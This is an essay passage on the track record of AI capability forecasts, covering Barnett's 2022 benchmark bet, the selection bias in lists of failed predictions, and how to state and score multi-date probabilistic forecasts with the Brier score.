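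Even people who expect rapid progress have revised their views in both directions. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that one of its members, Daniel, had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. But the group also admitted that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025, before METR published its trial with experienced developers.

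The mistakes on Barnett's list therefore explain why particular forecasts were careless, but not why skeptics of 2021–2023 so often underestimated progress, since the same carelessness led people to overestimate it in forecasts for 2025. The skeptics underestimated progress mainly because models improved unusually fast after they wrote, and some careful forecasters did so for the same reason.

### Hindsight and the misses people remember

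Barnett wrote in his retrospective that he was surprised so few people had wanted to bet against him, since anyone familiar with the benchmarks could have seen how poor his predictions were. The comments from 2022 suggest that this was much less obvious at the time. Only one person took the even bet. One commenter who worked with robots expected almost all the milestones to remain unmet in 2030, including both the APPS score and the IMO medal. Another expected all seven to be met by 2024, which was also wrong. The person whose alarming post started the argument thought only the MMLU and APPS milestones were likely, and nobody recorded the APPS milestone being met.

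The lack of takers was weak evidence about what people believed, because some refused the bet for reasons other than doubt. Several said that money would be worth little to them if AI became dangerous by 2030, and others objected that believing there was a 30% chance of danger did not commit anyone to accepting these odds.

Collections of bad predictions have a different problem because they favor predictions that attract attention. AI Forecast Ledger grades only "the loudest public predictions about AI", and by August 2026 it had counted one success among five settled forecasts. Loud predictions are usually extreme, so that record is weak evidence about forecasters in general. One Codeforces user thought no AI would beat the site's champion this century, and people repeat that comment because it turned out so badly. Someone who wrote in 2022 that models would improve a good deal but still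 need supervision in 2026 was closer to the truth, though people had no reason to repeat the prediction.

A fair estimate of how often skeptics missed would need a list of forecasts drawn up before anyone knew the results. Metaculus and Manifold come closest to providing one because their questions stay on record, but their users chose which questions to ask, and the sites annulled some questions.

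### What a better forecast in 2022 would have contained

Most of the information Barnett lacked was available when he made the bet. He could have read 20 random problems from each benchmark in an afternoon. For APPS, he could also have run the best model he had access to, checked some of the passing programs by hand, and read DeepMind's table of false positives.

A good forecast would also have specified the system. In 2022, a single draft from a code model, a million drafts filtered by tests, and a model trained on test results already had very different prospects. A forecaster who expected single drafts to stay unreliable could have said so without ruling out the other two. The forecast also needed a substitute benchmark, such as problems from the following year's contests, in case researchers abandoned the original.

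Probabilities for several dates would have been more informative than one deadline. At the end of 2022, a cautious forecaster might have given a 15% chance that some system would solve 80% of new competition-level problems within ten submissions by the end of 2024, a 50% chance by the end of 2026, and a 75% chance by the end of 2030. These illustrative numbers allow for both the large number of samples AlphaCode needed and the possibility that a better model would need far fewer.

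The forecaster could then have named an early sign that would lead them to revise those numbers. For example, if the next system matched AlphaCode's success rate with a tenth as many samples, that would weaken the argument based on how many samples the models needed, years before any system won a contest.

Such forecasts are also easy to score with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. If the event happens, a forecast of 15% scores about 0.72, and "never", taken literally as 0%, scores the maximum of 1.
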